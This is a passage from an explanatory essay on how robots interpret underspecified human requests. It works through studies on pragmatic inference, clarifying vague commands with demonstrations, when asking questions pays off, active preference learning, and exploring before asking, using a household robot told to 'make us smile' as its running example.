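The pragmatic listeners did better, but those with a wrong idea of the guide's situation lost some of the advantage. Oddly, inferring $H$ worked slightly better than knowing it. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that people did not follow the model exactly, so a listener that allowed for some uncertainty did better. The model also predicted that guides would exaggerate, for instance by giving a good feature 2 points instead of 1 to make sure the tourist picked it, but participants regularly chose the true value.

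The robot has to consider $H$ as soon as it hears "make us smile". The family might mean this evening, because it has been a bad day, or every evening from now on. This is the fourth of the six decisions in the sentence, and the wording of a request can help with it. "Tell the one about the parrot" is probably about tonight, whereas "we like silly jokes" probably isn't. "Make us smile" could be either, and a listener that infers $H$ would leave both open. Real requests are harder to interpret than those in the game, where guides chose from a fixed set of 25 utterances and both sides agreed on what every word meant.

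### A vague command and a demonstration

Words are easier to interpret alongside something else the speaker has done. Hwang and colleagues used this to work out what someone means by "Stay away" when guiding a robot arm that carries a mug. Their system gives a language model the command, the path the person demonstrated, and the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstrated path bends away from a laptop that the shortest path would pass close to, the model can complete the command as "Stay away from the laptop".

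A language model then marks which of the 19 numbers in the robot's state matter for that command. During training, the system adds random noise to the unmarked numbers and penalises the reward function if its output changes. This discourages the function from relying on, say, the person's position when the command was about the laptop. Deleting the unmarked numbers instead did badly when a language model did the marking, because the function couldn't recover anything the model had left out by mistake.

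The model completed the vague commands correctly 76.4 per cent of the time. Clarifying a command raised the share of the model's marked numbers that were relevant from 53 to 71 per cent. The share of all relevant numbers that it marked fell slightly, from 91 to 88 per cent. With clear commands, a reward learner that received the words only as an extra input needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

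The vague commands covered only six preferences, each about one object, and the researchers used the most accurate of five rounds of clarification for the reward learning. A family that says "not like that" could mean the joke, the volume or the time of night, and there may be no shortest path to compare the evening with. The system also never asks what the person meant, so if it completes the command wrongly, it learns from the wrong command.

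### When a question is worth asking

Asking has an advantage over guessing, but it interrupts people. Suppose the robot has three plans for the evening. It scores each plan under each of the three possible goals and weights the scores by how probable it considered each goal after the request.

| Plan | Amusement (90%) | Photograph (9%) | Any smiles (1%) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
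| Jokes | 8 | 2 | 4 | **7.42** | 2 |
| One photograph, then jokes | 7 | 8 | 5 | 7.07 | **5** |
| Posing all evening | −5 | 6 | 10 | −3.86 | −5 |

A robot that goes by the average tells jokes, and a cautious one takes a photograph first. If the robot could ask the family and get a reliable answer, it would pick the best plan for whichever goal was right and average 8.02, which is 0.60 more than the best plan averages without asking. It should ask only if interrupting the family would lower the score by less than that. For a literal listener, which still gives the goals probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, asking raises the average by 1.1, from 7.1 to 8.2. Good inference therefore reduces the need for questions, but the robot will still need to ask some and decide what to ask about.

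### What varies between demonstrations

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for questions in the way people teach. Someone shows a robot several times how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The cup is upright every time, but its distance from a laptop varies. The person may not care about the laptop, or may care but have been too busy keeping the cup level. In the researchers' model, the probability of demonstrating a path $\tau$ (tau) is

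$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

where $\phi_i$ is a feature of the path, such as distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about it, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention the person paid to it. Only the product $\beta_i \theta_i$ affects the path. It is zero if the person doesn't care and also if the person wasn't paying attention, so no number of inattentive demonstrations could tell the robot which was true.

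The robot therefore measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrations where the features the demonstrator attended to are known. A language model first removes features that people are unlikely to care about, such as the distance from an apple. The robot then announces which feature it is uncertain about ("I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop") and asks for new demonstrations. When it learns from these, it gives more weight to the feature it named.

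In simulation, this method usually recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about features at random. Merker and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real robot arm. When the robot named the feature, the learned reward improved by 0.021, on a scale where the available paths span a range of 1. It got worse by 0.018 when the robot gave no guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot showed people its own attempt and left them to identify the fault, which they often misidentified.

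The improvement is small, and much of it came from the weighting. Without the extra weight, the demonstrations that followed an explanation made the reward worse by 0.017. With the extra weight applied in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Nearly everyone who heard an explanation did report concentrating on the named feature, but the robot's gain depended on assuming that they would. People did not find the method with explanations less tiring, and only five of the 12 liked it best.

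### Choosing between two options

A person who struggled to show something the first time may struggle again. In a follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows people two possible paths and asks which they prefer. This is active preference learning, in which the learner chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. A question whose answer the robot can already predict with 90 per cent confidence yields about 0.47 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a question whose answer it can't predict at all.

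The usual method starts from the robot's conclusions from the demonstrations, so it uses its early questions to correct false conclusions about features that the person neglected. The new method keeps those conclusions only for features that the person demonstrated consistently. It assumes nothing about the neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant ones have a weight near zero. The robot is then most uncertain about the neglected features, so the most informative questions are about them. In simulation, the learned reward was on average 13 per cent better than the usual method's after five questions, and 11 per cent better after ten.

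The robot can also tell people which feature to think about when they answer. In simulations with one neglected feature, this helped for the first few questions but then became harmful, because the answers showed how people felt about the feature but not how much it mattered compared with everything else. If the household robot kept asking "thinking only about the jokes, which evening was better?", it would learn the family's taste in jokes very well but might give jokes more weight than sleep.

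In a study with 12 new participants, the better starting beliefs and the explanations each improved the reward learned after ten questions, and together they improved it by more than the sum of their separate gains. Explanations made the questions easier and less tiring to answer. Participants reported much less physical effort (3.8 out of 100) than people in the earlier study, who had moved the robot arm by hand (31.7), but mental effort did not clearly differ.

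Both studies by Merker and colleagues start from a list of features that is supposed to contain everything relevant. If a relevant feature is missing, the answers may make the robot confident about something false. Suppose the household robot considers only two explanations of the family's choices. If they love jokes, it expects them to pick joke evenings over music evenings 80 per cent of the time, and if they love music, 20 per cent of the time. In fact they care about neither and pick whichever evening ends earlier, which is the joke evening 60 per cent of the time. After ten answers, six of them for jokes, the odds in favour of "they love jokes" are 16 to 1. After 100 answers in the same proportion, the odds are more than a trillion to one, and the robot has no reason to ask more questions.

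### Looking before asking

Sometimes an instruction leaves out information that the speaker doesn't have but the robot can find by exploring its surroundings. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) gave a four-legged robot tasks such as finding the barrel with the hazardous contents, without telling it where the barrels were or what would count as a hazard. A language model keeps a written list of confirmed facts, hypotheses and things still to check. It uses the list to choose the robot's next action, such as walking to a possible barrel, pulling off a tarpaulin or reading a sign, and then updates the list.

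The robot succeeded at 13 of 15 tasks, compared with 14 when the researchers gave it step-by-step instructions and 3 when it made a plan from its map and never checked it. Building a detailed map in advance did not remove the need to look. On nine of the tasks, a system that searched a map full of written descriptions succeeded only twice, because the descriptions were too general or the object was hidden. Checking slowed the robot, which needed nearly twice as many actions as it did with full instructions. The researchers tried each task only once, so the exact success rates could easily change.

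A household robot could use the same approach to find out whether the baby is asleep or someone is on the phone, and asking would be annoying. But Ravichandran and colleagues assume that a camera can see everything the robot needs to know once it is in the right place. One of their robot's two main kinds of failure was misunderstanding the request. For example, when someone asked for something to carry a robot outside, it suggested a packing box instead of a cart. A short question to the person might have helped, but more looking wouldn't have, because the robot had already found an object that fit its interpretation of the request.

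### When people have no answer yet

All these methods assume that people have a goal for the robot to discover, and in the experiments the researchers supplied one. The mushroom guides knew what each feature was worth, Hwang and colleagues' demonstrators followed preferences from a list, and Merker and colleagues told participants to keep the mug upright, low, and away from people and the laptop. The results therefore show how well a robot can recover a goal that someone already has, but not what happens when it asks a family about something they have never thought about.

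In the study of preference questions, one participant was unsure how much weight to give the feature the robot had named relative to the others. The researchers had specified the four objectives in words, but the trade-offs between them only through three example paths. For "make us smile", nobody will have specified the trade-offs at all. The family may disagree about whether a smile counts if it starts as a pose for the camera and turns into real laughter, or they may give different answers on different days.

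If the mother chooses the photograph evening five times out of ten, the robot will give the two evenings the same reward, whether she is indifferent or torn between them. Philosophers tell these apart by making one option slightly better. If she is indifferent, five minutes' less posing should make her choose the photographs every time, but if she is torn, she will probably still be torn. The robot could run this test with two or three extra questions, but it would still have to choose an evening for her or leave the choice to her each time.
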